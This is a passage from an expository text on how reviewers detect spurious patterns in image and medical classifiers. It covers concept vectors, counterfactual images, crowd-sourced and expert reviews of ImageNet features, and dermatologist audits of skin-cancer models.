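However, a highlighted square in a shortcut map may be one that both models used unusually little, because a square counts towards the correlation whether both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. The method also requires someone to name the attribute in advance and label it, so it could not have found the horse watermark before anyone knew about it.

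### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for something people can name. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures of a concept, taken from a search engine. The analyst feeds both sets through the network and records each picture's activity in one layer as a list of numbers, one for each unit. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side.

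The next step is to measure whether the score for "zebra" rises when the activity moves a little in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, and ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to that activity. In a layer with only two units, a vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a gradient of (2, −1) give S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so adding "stripedness" raises the zebra score for this picture.

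TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", repeats this for all the zebra pictures and reports the share with a positive result:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If S is positive for 460 of 500 pictures, the score is 0.92. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it is the same whether stripes had a small or large effect on each picture. Unlike an attribution map, the score summarizes a whole category, and it can handle concepts that have no fixed location.

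Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues fit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, this test confirmed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Kim and colleagues describe these results as matching common sense, but a reviewer might well call the husky pattern spurious, because a husky is not part of a sled.

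Passing the random test doesn't show that the vector stands for exactly the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. Pahde and colleagues warn that unrelated signals in the data can also pull the vector in the wrong direction. Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes plus the brightness of the picture, and unit 2 responds to brightness alone. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract unit 2 from unit 1, so the vector points along (1, −1), although adding stripes changes only unit 1. A model whose score depends only on unit 2, and falls as unit 2 rises, would then get a positive result for stripes even though it doesn't use them. Pahde and colleagues recommend a different way of fitting the vector that is less affected by unrelated signals.

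The main limitation is that someone must first think of the concept. An analyst checking the horse classifier might have tested "rider", "saddle" and "grass" and learned nothing about the watermark. Software can search a layer for frequent directions without being given a concept, but Pahde and colleagues point out that people still have to inspect those directions to find out what they represent, and that the pattern of interest may not be among them. Reviewers who start from neural features, the units or combinations of units that respond to one kind of content, also have to work out what each feature represents.

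### Counterfactual images

A reviewer who has thought of colour can recolour an apple by hand. With a generative model, which produces new pictures, the reviewer can see changes that nobody thought of. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to take a skin picture and a target output, such as a malignancy score between 0.9 and 1, and to produce an altered picture. Training rewarded the generator for meeting three conditions:

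- The classifier under review gives the altered picture roughly the target score.
- A second network cannot tell the altered picture from a real photograph.
- Putting the altered picture back through the generator, with the original score as the target, roughly restores the original.

The last condition keeps the changes small, and people partly decide how small. DeGrave and colleagues adapted an earlier method that gave this condition a weight of 100. After looking at the results, they lowered the weight to 3 so that the differences would be large enough to see.

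They also corrected a fault in the earlier method. Its second network compared an altered "malignant" picture only with real pictures that the classifier had rated about equally malignant. If many of those contained a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers, even for a classifier that ignored them. The new version compares altered pictures with all real pictures, so a ruler should appear only if it helps to change the score.

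A generator can introduce the same distortion into every picture it makes. Suppose it slightly blurs the hair. A reviewer who compares a "malignant" version with the original might conclude that the classifier treats blurred hair as a sign of cancer. DeGrave and colleagues therefore made two versions of each picture, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. The hair is blurred in both, so the differences between them are more likely to be ones that matter to the classifier. This works only for distortions that affect both versions equally.

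Before using the pairs, the researchers discarded any whose two pictures fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold, and dermatologists rejected pictures with visible flaws. The pairs had suggested that making a picture pinker moved the score of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and that of another, Scanoma, towards malignant. The researchers tested this directly by tinting 20,260 skin pictures with ordinary colour software, and the scores moved in the same directions. They could not test most of the other patterns this way, because no available tool could reliably add, say, an irregular network of pigment without changing anything else.

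Even a pair that passes these checks may be open to more than one interpretation. Some "malignant" versions had darker skin around the mole, which could represent a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting or both. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell its counterfactual retinal images from real ones, but realism doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a realistic image can still contain changes that the classifier ignores.

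### Are the displays true to the model?

To check whether a display is accurate, researchers need a model whose learned pattern they already know. Rahman, Islam and colleagues built such models in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026). They took seven concepts from a checklist that doctors use for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and used four in the main test: pigment network, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded).

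Their image generator had one setting for each concept. To audit a classifier, they raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six fixed, and measured the change in the classifier's score. To test the audit, they trained control classifiers, each to detect a single concept. A sound audit should find that this concept's setting has the largest effect on the score.

The first attempt failed because a control was faulty. For blue-whitish veil, another concept on the checklist, the researchers had compared the quarter of pictures rated highest for veil with the quarter rated lowest. Almost no picture had a clear veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The control had apparently learned vascular structures, among other things, and this showed up in the audit. Their version of TCAV "passed" the same control because they had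 chosen its example pictures using the same ratings.

They then built 16 matched controls, four for each concept. They paired every picture rated high for a concept with one rated low for it but similar in the other six. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.158 in any other. The researchers also tried TCAV as implemented in Captum, a software library, and a plain regression of each classifier's scores on the concept ratings of real pictures.

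| Method | Matched controls where it found the target | Agreement between retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Concept vectors (their own TCAV) | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| Concept vectors (Captum's TCAV) | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Regression on concept ratings | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The last column is the average correlation between a method's results for two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points.

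The score of 16 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it looks. The four controls for each concept share training pairs, so the result is closer to four successes than to 16. The model that rated the concepts had also supplied the ratings used to train the generator, so an error in that model could have made the audit and the controls agree. Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with ratings from a second model. The audit found the target in all 12 controls for three concepts, but there were too few suitable pairs to test regression structures.

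The result for concept vectors is partly due to the layers in which the researchers measured them. In the last layers of two of the three network types, the gradient is the same for every picture. S(x) is therefore positive for all pictures or for none, so each score is exactly 0 or 1. The method might do better in other layers.

The regression did as well as the audit on the controls, but the two methods gave different results for the real melanoma classifiers. The regression gave the most weight to vascular structures, while the audit found the largest effect for pigmentation. The controls were an easy test for the regression because matching had removed the correlations between concepts that usually distort its results. These concepts often occur together in the data used to train the real classifiers.

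### Shuffled labels and a knob that moves too much

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so the label "melanoma" had no real connection to the pictures. An audit of these classifiers should find nothing, but 13% of the tests gave a positive and statistically significant effect. Under the rule used for the matched controls, four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors. The output of a network that has learned nothing about melanoma still changes when a picture changes a lot, and the statistical test measured only whether the output changed consistently across generated pictures.

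The size of the effect was more informative than its significance. Because some models give much more varied scores than others, the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the classifier's scores on real pictures. On this scale, the pigmentation knob had an average effect of 1.01 on the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 on the shuffled ones, although the 95th percentile for the shuffled ones was 0.88, close to the melanoma average. The effect also appeared in all nine melanoma classifiers that the researchers trained later and all six that they trained on a second data set, so it is probably real. The effect of regression structures did not carry over to the second data set.

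The knobs were imprecise. Turning up pigmentation raised the pigmentation rating by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the rating for blue-whitish veil by 7.2. A reviewer who saw only the knob's label would have attributed the effect of both features to pigmentation alone.

These results suggest what a careful reviewer should ask for before trusting a display:

- **Models with a known answer.** For the fruit classifier, developers could train one model on data where only colour predicts the label and another where only shape does, and check that the display tells them apart. Someone should also check that the two groups of pictures in each control differ only in the intended way.
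- **Models with nothing to find.** These can be models trained on shuffled labels, and there should be several. The first shuffled model in the melanoma study looked reassuringly unresponsive, but mainly because its scores hardly varied at all. Kim and colleagues cite a similar problem with attribution maps, some of which look much the same for a network with random weights as for a trained one.
- **A direct edit where possible.** Cutting out the watermark and pasting it onto a car were more convincing than any map.
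- **A record of everything else that changed.** For counterfactuals, this means measuring the other concepts and the overall colour of the picture, preferably with a model that was not used to build the generator.

The last of these can affect the verdict. When Rahman and colleagues broke down the effect of the pigmentation knob, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of it, but the change in the picture's overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation did. This analysis was exploratory and left most of the variation in the scores unexplained. Still, dermatologists use pigmentation to recognize melanoma, whereas overall colour can depend on the camera and the lighting. A reviewer who approved "pigmentation" as a core pattern might therefore also be approving a spurious one.

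## How do reviewers sort through thousands of learned patterns?

A person can judge one pattern in under a minute, but a network has more patterns than anyone could review. ResNet-50 represents a picture as 2,048 numbers just before its final step. Each number is a neural feature, which might respond to flowers or wire fencing. To score a category, the network multiplies each feature by a weight for that category and adds up the results. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so there are more than two million category-feature pairs. Each pair may need to be judged separately. For example, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) describe a feature in *Spuriosity Rankings* that responds to flowers, which is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

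Reviewers use software to shortlist the patterns. Two groups, at the University of Maryland and the University of Tübingen, reviewed all 1,000 ImageNet categories this way. They chose their shortlists differently, and each found patterns that the other missed.

### Choosing five features

One way to shorten the list is to change the network. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) refitted the final step of a ResNet-50 with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each category then used only 20 to 30 features, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. To test whether people could understand the simpler network, they showed crowd workers five of its features for an unnamed category and asked which of three pictures fitted best. The workers chose the picture the network scored highest 63% of the time, compared with 36%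 for the original final step, which was barely better than guessing.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, the first of the Maryland reviews, kept all the weights and ranked the features instead. They averaged each feature over the training pictures that the network assigned to a category, then multiplied by the weight:

importance = average activation × weight

A feature with an average activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 has an importance of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it ranks below one with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.9. Singla and Feizi chose 232 categories on which networks did especially well or badly and kept the top five features for each, which gave them 1,160 pairs of category and feature to review.

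They reviewed a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which means developers slightly altered the training pictures to mislead the network. People find the features of such "robust" networks easier to recognize, but these networks are less accurate, so few people would use one in practice. In the review, it stands in for other networks trained on the same pictures.

### What the crowd workers saw

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The left half of their screen showed one feature in three ways:

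- the five pictures that activated it most, among those the network had assigned to the category
- the same pictures with attribution maps of where the feature was active
- the same pictures again, altered by software to make the feature even more active.

The altered pictures were meant for maps that covered two things. In one example, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the feature responded to the wires. The right half of the screen showed the category's names, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three sample pictures.

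Workers then classified the marked region as part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The form gave examples: whiskers are part of a cat, but a baby is not part of a bassinet. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason, which the researchers rejected if it was short or generic. In their reasons, workers mentioned the "highlighted" pictures more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones only 29 times, so most seem to have relied on the highlighted ones.

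Five workers judged each pair. The feature counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background". Workers earned 10 cents per task and averaged $8 an hour, which implies about 45 seconds per judgement and $580 in wages for the whole review.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and these came from 93 categories. They judged all five features spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts. Features ranked fourth or fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so a longer shortlist would probably have turned up more. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the review to the other 768 categories in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. This brought the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 categories.

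### A dog without legs

Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious pattern as one you could remove without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognizable when its legs are out of view. The workers had applied the definition correctly, so the problem was the definition itself, and the researchers replaced it with the question of whether the pattern is part of the object.

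Taking a majority vote doesn't help with this kind of mistake. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if all five follow the same bad instruction, they will tend to make the same mistake.

Workers can also disagree about what a map marks. Wang and colleagues published the individual votes on one feature for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat. Three workers chose "background" or "separate object", and two of them named the mountain behind the animal. The other two chose "main object", and one explained that the focus was on the ibex's leg and head. The feature therefore counted as spurious by a single vote.

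### Principal components

Ranking features by their average contribution can miss a pattern that appears in only some of the pictures. Suppose one feature responds to bird feeders and adds 10 to the hummingbird score in 15% of hummingbird pictures, but nothing in the rest. Another responds to the bird's body and adds between 4 and 6 in every picture. The feeder feature adds only 1.5 on average, so it ranks well below the body feature, even though it adds more to the score in the pictures where it responds.

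Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the Tübingen review, therefore looked for variation within each category. For a picture x, let ψ(x) be the list of the 2,048 contributions to the category's score, each one a feature times its weight. Let ψ̄ be the average of these lists over the category's training pictures. Principal component analysis finds the direction v₁ along which the lists vary most around this average. It then finds the direction v₂, at right angles to v₁, that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a component, which combines many neural features. The contribution of component l to the score is:

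α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l)

Suppose there are only two features, the average list is (4, 2), and a component points along (0.6, 0.8). A picture with the list (5.2, 3.6) differs from the average by (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 units in that direction. The component's entries add up to 1.4, so α is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, which is how much this component adds to the difference between the picture's score and the category's average. The α values for all the components add up to the whole difference.

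Each category has 2,048 components, but the variation they capture falls off quickly, so Neuhaus and colleagues kept the top 128. For each of these, software altered a plain grey picture to increase α. The researchers then kept the ten components whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigned to the category. This step favours patterns that can trigger the answer by themselves. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious pattern "harmful" if the network assigns a picture to the category when it contains only the pattern and not the object.

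### Thirteen hours of labelling

The reviewer saw the generated picture for a component, the five training pictures with the highest α, and attribution maps for all six. There were two buttons, "spurious" and "not spurious". A component counted as spurious only if it met three written criteria:

1. The generated picture mainly shows an object that does not belong to the category.
2. The five training pictures consistently show this object.
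3. The maps mostly mark something other than the category's own object.

One machine-learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 categories in about 13 hours, spending 45 seconds on each category's ten components. A crowd worker spent about that long on one feature. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 categories.

The second reviewer agreed with 96% of the first reviewer's "spurious" labels, so in the second's opinion the first rarely raised a false alarm. But the second reviewer did not check the other 9,663 components, so nobody knows how many spurious patterns the first one missed. If the first reviewer had wrongly passed just 1% of those components, that would be about 97 missed patterns, nearly a third of the number found. A second review of a few hundred randomly chosen "not spurious" components would have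 given an estimate of how many were missed.

### Feeders without hummingbirds

Both groups then tested whether ordinary networks rely on the patterns that people had marked. Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured how much a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell. On drakes (male ducks), the network was right 95.4% of the time without noise. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Wang and colleagues, who include Singla and Feizi, later dropped this test because noisy pictures are unnatural, the results depended on the amount of noise, and some newer networks were trained on noisy pictures, which makes the test unfair to the others.

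Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from real photographs that contained a spurious object but not the object the category is named for. They searched a public collection of 9 million pictures and kept 75 for each of 100 spurious components. A picture qualified only if two people agreed that it met these criteria and at least two of four networks predicted the absent object's category.

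Because the researchers used the networks to help select these pictures, the test set can't show how often a feeder alone causes a wrong classification. A smaller test gives a better idea, because the researchers collected its pictures without using any network. It has ten pictures each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, buildings and canals without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The network they had reviewed classified six of the feeder pictures as "hummingbird", eight of the building and canal pictures as "gondola", and seven of the flag pictures as "flagpole".

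They also used Spurious ImageNet to compare many other networks, most of which had not been used to choose the pictures. They measured how well each network separated these pictures from real examples of the category. A score of 1 means the network always gave the real examples a higher probability, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The reviewed network scored 0.630, and the best network trained only on ImageNet scored 0.882. One network's score rose from 0.850 to 0.917 when its developers trained it first on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate categories for flags and bird feeders.

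These results suggest that the patterns come mainly from the training pictures rather than from one unusual network. But a network with a high score can still rely on a spurious pattern. One network scored 0.93 for quills and still labeled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting with no quill as "quill".

### Crowd workers and researchers compared

| | Maryland | Tübingen |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns judged | 5,000 single features | 10,000 components |
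| Reviewers | Five crowd workers, majority vote | One researcher, with a second checking the positives |
| Question | Is the marked region part of the object? | Does the component meet all three criteria? |
| Judged spurious | 630 (12.6%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| Categories affected | 357 | 233 |

The crowd workers marked a larger share of patterns as spurious, as expected from their looser criterion. But they reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 categories in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbirds, koalas and freight cars. The Tübingen reviewers had found plants as a spurious feature for koalas and graffiti for freight cars.

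The two groups never judged the same patterns, so these differences don't show that researchers are better judges. In the hummingbird category, the five features shown to crowd workers did not include the feeder, so the workers could not reject it. The shortlists also contained repeats. For badgers, three of the five features had the same five top pictures, so the workers were judging much the same pattern three times.

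One of these repeats shows how inconsistent majority votes can be. Four of the five features for "groom" had nearly identical pictures and similar maps, yet the workers marked three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four verdicts came from 3–2 votes. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that requiring two labellers to agree prevents such inconsistencies. This rule makes false alarms less likely, but a spurious pattern goes unflagged if either labeller misses it. To find out which kind of reviewer is more accurate, someone would have to give both kinds the same screens, including some patterns already known to be spurious or core.

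### Sorting a whole category

A verdict on one feature can be extended to every picture in the category. For each picture, Wang and colleagues took the features that the crowd workers had marked spurious and calculated how far each one was above or below its average for the category:

spuriosity = average of (activation − category mean) / (category standard deviation)

If a category has two spurious features, a picture that is 2 standard deviations above the mean on one and average on the other has a spuriosity of 1. Sorting otter pictures by spuriosity puts those with rippling water at the top and those with otters on land at the bottom. A reviewer can then find the rare cases without searching through more than a thousand pictures.

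This works only if a feature responds to the same thing in other pictures as it did in the five that the workers judged. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi asked workers to compare maps for 15 of the 260 pictures that activated each feature most. The workers confirmed that the maps marked the same thing for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. For the other 83 of the 630 spurious features, the workers' original judgment may therefore not apply to other pictures.

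Wang and colleagues tested 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test pictures in each category. Every network was less accurate on the low-ranked pictures, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Some of this gap may arise because a picture of an otter on land is unusual in other ways too. Retraining only the final step on low-ranked pictures reduced the gap to under 5 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

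In 15.7% of the categories, the networks did better without the spurious pattern. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked pictures, which showed most of a car, and ImageNet also has categories for cars. Nearly two-thirds of the spurious features were core for some other category, so a feature that is spurious for one category can easily suggest another. The labels may also contribute, since in the five most extreme categories, 80% of the high-ranked pictures contained objects from more than one category, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

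### What the question decides in advance

A formula chose the 5,000 pairs that the Maryland workers judged, out of about two million. Reviewers can also choose for themselves what to examine. *SAEfarer*, a tool described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), lists a text classifier's features in a table that reviewers can rank and filter. They might start with the features that are most often active when the classifier makes mistakes.

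The wording of the question also partly determines which patterns reviewers call spurious. Both reviews count a pattern as acceptable if it is part of the object and spurious if it is not. Wong and colleagues had asked crowd workers a similar question and explained that they chose this notion of a spurious pattern because "it is easy for humans to verify". But the rule is wrong in some cases. A flame is spurious under this rule because it is not part of a matchstick. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi point out that a flame can be so bright that it hides the match, and is then useful evidence that a match is there.

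The opposite error is more serious. Maps of the colour rule for fruit would mark the apple. Workers would correctly answer that the marked region is part of the main object, so the rule would be wrongly labelled as core.

Patterns with no location in the picture are even harder to find. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method might miss signals such as gender or race, which neither the maps nor the altered pictures can show. Wang and colleagues partly solved this by also looking at the pictures that activate a feature *least*. They examined a model that sorts the CelebA faces into blond and brown hair. Some of its features responded to faces instead of hair, and the people in the top and bottom pictures differed in skin colour, which a reviewer who saw only the top five pictures and their maps could easily have missed. Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to report this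 bias in CelebA.

Software can also do the sorting when reviewers only need to know where a pattern lies. Wang and colleagues suggest outlining the object automatically and flagging any feature whose map falls mostly outside it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) instead uses boxes that people had already drawn around the objects in 50,000 ImageNet pictures. In many of these pictures, the box covers almost the whole image, so it is little help in identifying the background.

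A criterion written for a specific task can avoid some of these problems. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a language model written instructions for scoring the features of a chest X-ray classifier from 0 (core) to 10 (spurious). The classifier is meant to detect a collapsed lung, and the instructions define a spurious cue as something that is "not itself evidence" of that condition, listing examples such as chest drains, image borders and the patient's position. Under this rule, a chin or an arm is spurious even though it is part of the patient. Writing the list required knowledge of both the medicine and the equipment.

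### Reviews since 2025

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent counterpart to the ImageNet reviews, starts from a model's mistakes instead of its features. The researchers collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, then asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious pattern could explain. It flagged 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those, or 11%.

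The researchers then generated ten pictures with each suspected pattern and ten without it. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the pattern was present. Of the 194 cases that people had accepted, 124 passed. With ten pictures in each group, 30 points is a difference of only three pictures, so some cases may have passed or failed by chance. As in the Tübingen review, people checked only the positives, and nobody looked at the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o had not flagged. Because the method starts from errors, it also misses any spurious pattern that led to a correct answer.

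Members of both ImageNet groups have since turned to automated searches. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), from the Tübingen group, searched for pictures that make vision-language models report objects that are not there. It covered 380 kinds of object and found more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures. A reviewer who spent 45 seconds on each group would need about 240 hours.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues at Maryland (2025) developed *SpurLens* to cover more patterns than the crowd review, which found nothing spurious in nearly two-thirds of the categories. GPT-4 lists things that often appear alongside an object. A filter removes candidates that are part of the object, such as a laptop's screen, or hard for a detection program to find, such as sunlight. The program then ranks pictures by whether they contain each remaining candidate, and the researchers measure how much a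 model's answers change with the ranking. People did not choose the candidates, but they checked a sample of the program's detections and agreed with 90% of them on ImageNet.

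## What do domain experts notice that other reviewers miss?

Crowd workers can tell that a bird feeder is not part of a hummingbird because they already know what a hummingbird looks like. Medical models are harder to review because reviewers need to know about diseases, and often about how hospitals treat and photograph patients, to decide whether a history of asthma, a bluish haze over a mole or the height of a collarbone is an acceptable basis for a prediction. In three reviews of medical models, experts used such knowledge to explain patterns that would have puzzled or misled most other people. They also found patterns they could not explain, and rejecting all of those might mean rejecting a medical discovery.

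### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, as about 10% did. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate, but the team did not consider them safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method. Another model, made of rules that people could read, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

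Doctors could explain this. They considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, this care brought their risk below that of the general population.

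The pattern was therefore real and would have held up in any test on patients from the same hospitals, but it would have failed once a hospital acted on it. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The hospital's records show only the 5% death rate, because doctors did not send these patients home. A model trained on the records rates these patients as low risk. If the hospital then sends 1,000 of them home, 200 die instead of 50.

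More records from the same hospitals would only confirm the pattern. Someone would have to withhold intensive care to measure the risk without it, and Caruana (2017) points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

Anyone might find it odd that asthma is linked to a lower risk of death, but a person without medical knowledge could easily blame faulty records or suppose that asthma medicine protects the lungs. The doctors knew which patients went to intensive care and why, so they could tell that the pattern was real and when it would stop being true.

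Whether the pattern is acceptable still depends on the task. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the pneumonia model is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and for that purpose the model's lower risk estimate for patients with asthma is correct.

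### One curve for each piece of information

The team found the asthma pattern only because one of their models was readable. Caruana reasoned that the neural network had probably learned it too. Even if they could remove it, the network might have learned other bad patterns that the readable rules had not revealed.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to pneumonia with a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model works out a separate contribution from each piece of information about a patient and adds them up:

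log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, b is a constant, and each f is a function fitted to the data. In ordinary logistic regression, the contribution of age has to be a straight line, but in an additive model it can be a curve of almost any shape.

Suppose b is −2.2, which on its own gives a risk of 10%. If being 80 adds 0.8 and having asthma subtracts 0.4, an 80-year-old with asthma has a total of −1.8, or a risk of 14%. The same patient without asthma has a total of −1.4, or a risk of 20%.

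Because this model adds the contributions together, one graph of f₁ shows the whole effect of age. A doctor can check the whole model by going through the graphs one at a time. The version Caruana and colleagues used can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and blood pressure, which are harder to read. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana says these models are often as accurate as more complex ones.

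In the 2022 talk, Caruana lists a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway as other factors, besides asthma, that appeared to lower the risk. These patients probably also do better because they get help quickly. Caruana advises reviewers to look for sudden jumps at round numbers in the graphs too, because these almost always result from human behaviour or policy. For example, a jump at age 80 might reflect doctors' decisions about whom to admit, since patients' bodies do not change abruptly on that birthday.

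An expert who finds such a pattern can also correct it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Zijie Wang, Alex Kale and colleagues, 2022) presented GAM Changer, a program developed with physicians for editing the curves of additive models. In one example, doctors expect the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, so they redraw that part of the curve. The program shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history in which users can explain their edits. Physicians had begun using it on models that predict the risk of dying from pneumonia and the risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

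The asthma pattern is real in hospital records, so flattening the asthma curve will probably make the model slightly less accurate on those records. A drop on the accuracy display therefore doesn't show whether the doctor was right to flatten the curve, and a mistaken doctor could remove a sound pattern in the same way.

### Two dermatologists and five skin classifiers

Additive models work well when each input means something by itself, as age does. A doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how one pixel affects the risk of cancer. But images can also contain traces of doctors' decisions. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes a skin-cancer classifier approved in Europe that relied partly on purple surgical ink. Other researchers had found this by comparing the classifier's output before and after marking a patient's skin.

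The thesis also contains a revised account of the audit in which DeGrave and colleagues generated a benign-looking and a malignant-looking version of each skin picture. They audited five classifiers:

- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps for the public
- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier whose later version gained approval in Europe
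- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

Some of the pictures were ordinary photographs. Others were dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

The reviewers were two board-certified dermatologists on the research team, each with six years' experience. The software shuffled the pairs from all five classifiers and put the two versions of each picture in random order, so the dermatologists did not know which version the classifier had called malignant. Working separately, they first chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they could see.

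For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist wrote these descriptions in their own words. The team then grouped the terms into a list to speed up the work, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes. With 192 source pictures and five classifiers, that comes to about 24 hours for each dermatologist, nearly twice as long as the Tübingen researcher spent on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

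In the dermoscopic pictures alone, they recorded 45 kinds of difference, of which 29 concerned the mole or growth itself, 14 the surrounding skin and 2 the picture as a whole. The main findings from both kinds of picture included:

| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | What dermatologists know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Darker growth | Towards malignant, with one exception | Accepted sign of melanoma |
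| Irregular network of pigment | Towards malignant in three classifiers | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil | Towards malignant in some classifiers | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic pictures | May suggest where on the body the growth is |
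| Net-like texture of surrounding skin | Towards benign in two classifiers | Not an established sign |
| Pinker picture | Varied between classifiers | Probably lighting or camera settings |

A darker growth was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm was unusual in that it rated darker growths as less suspicious in dermoscopic pictures, which were not in its training data.

Asking whether a pattern is part of the main object, as ImageNet crowd workers did, would not have worked well here. Redness in a growth would pass that test, although dermatologists know that a pink rim can indicate melanoma but also occurs around harmless, irritated growths. Brown spots on the surrounding skin would fail, though they may indicate years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma.

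The dermatologists could also distinguish between mistakes that would look the same in a table of results. Scanoma wrongly classified one harmless growth as malignant, partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The same features worried the dermatologists, who would have taken a biopsy. Another false alarm occurred partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture, a reason a dermatologist would find much harder to defend.

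### How far the dermatologists agreed

DeGrave and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure whether each dermatologist and each classifier chose the same version as more likely to be malignant:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a dermatologist and a classifier agreed on 80 of 100 pairs, and chance alone would give 50, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

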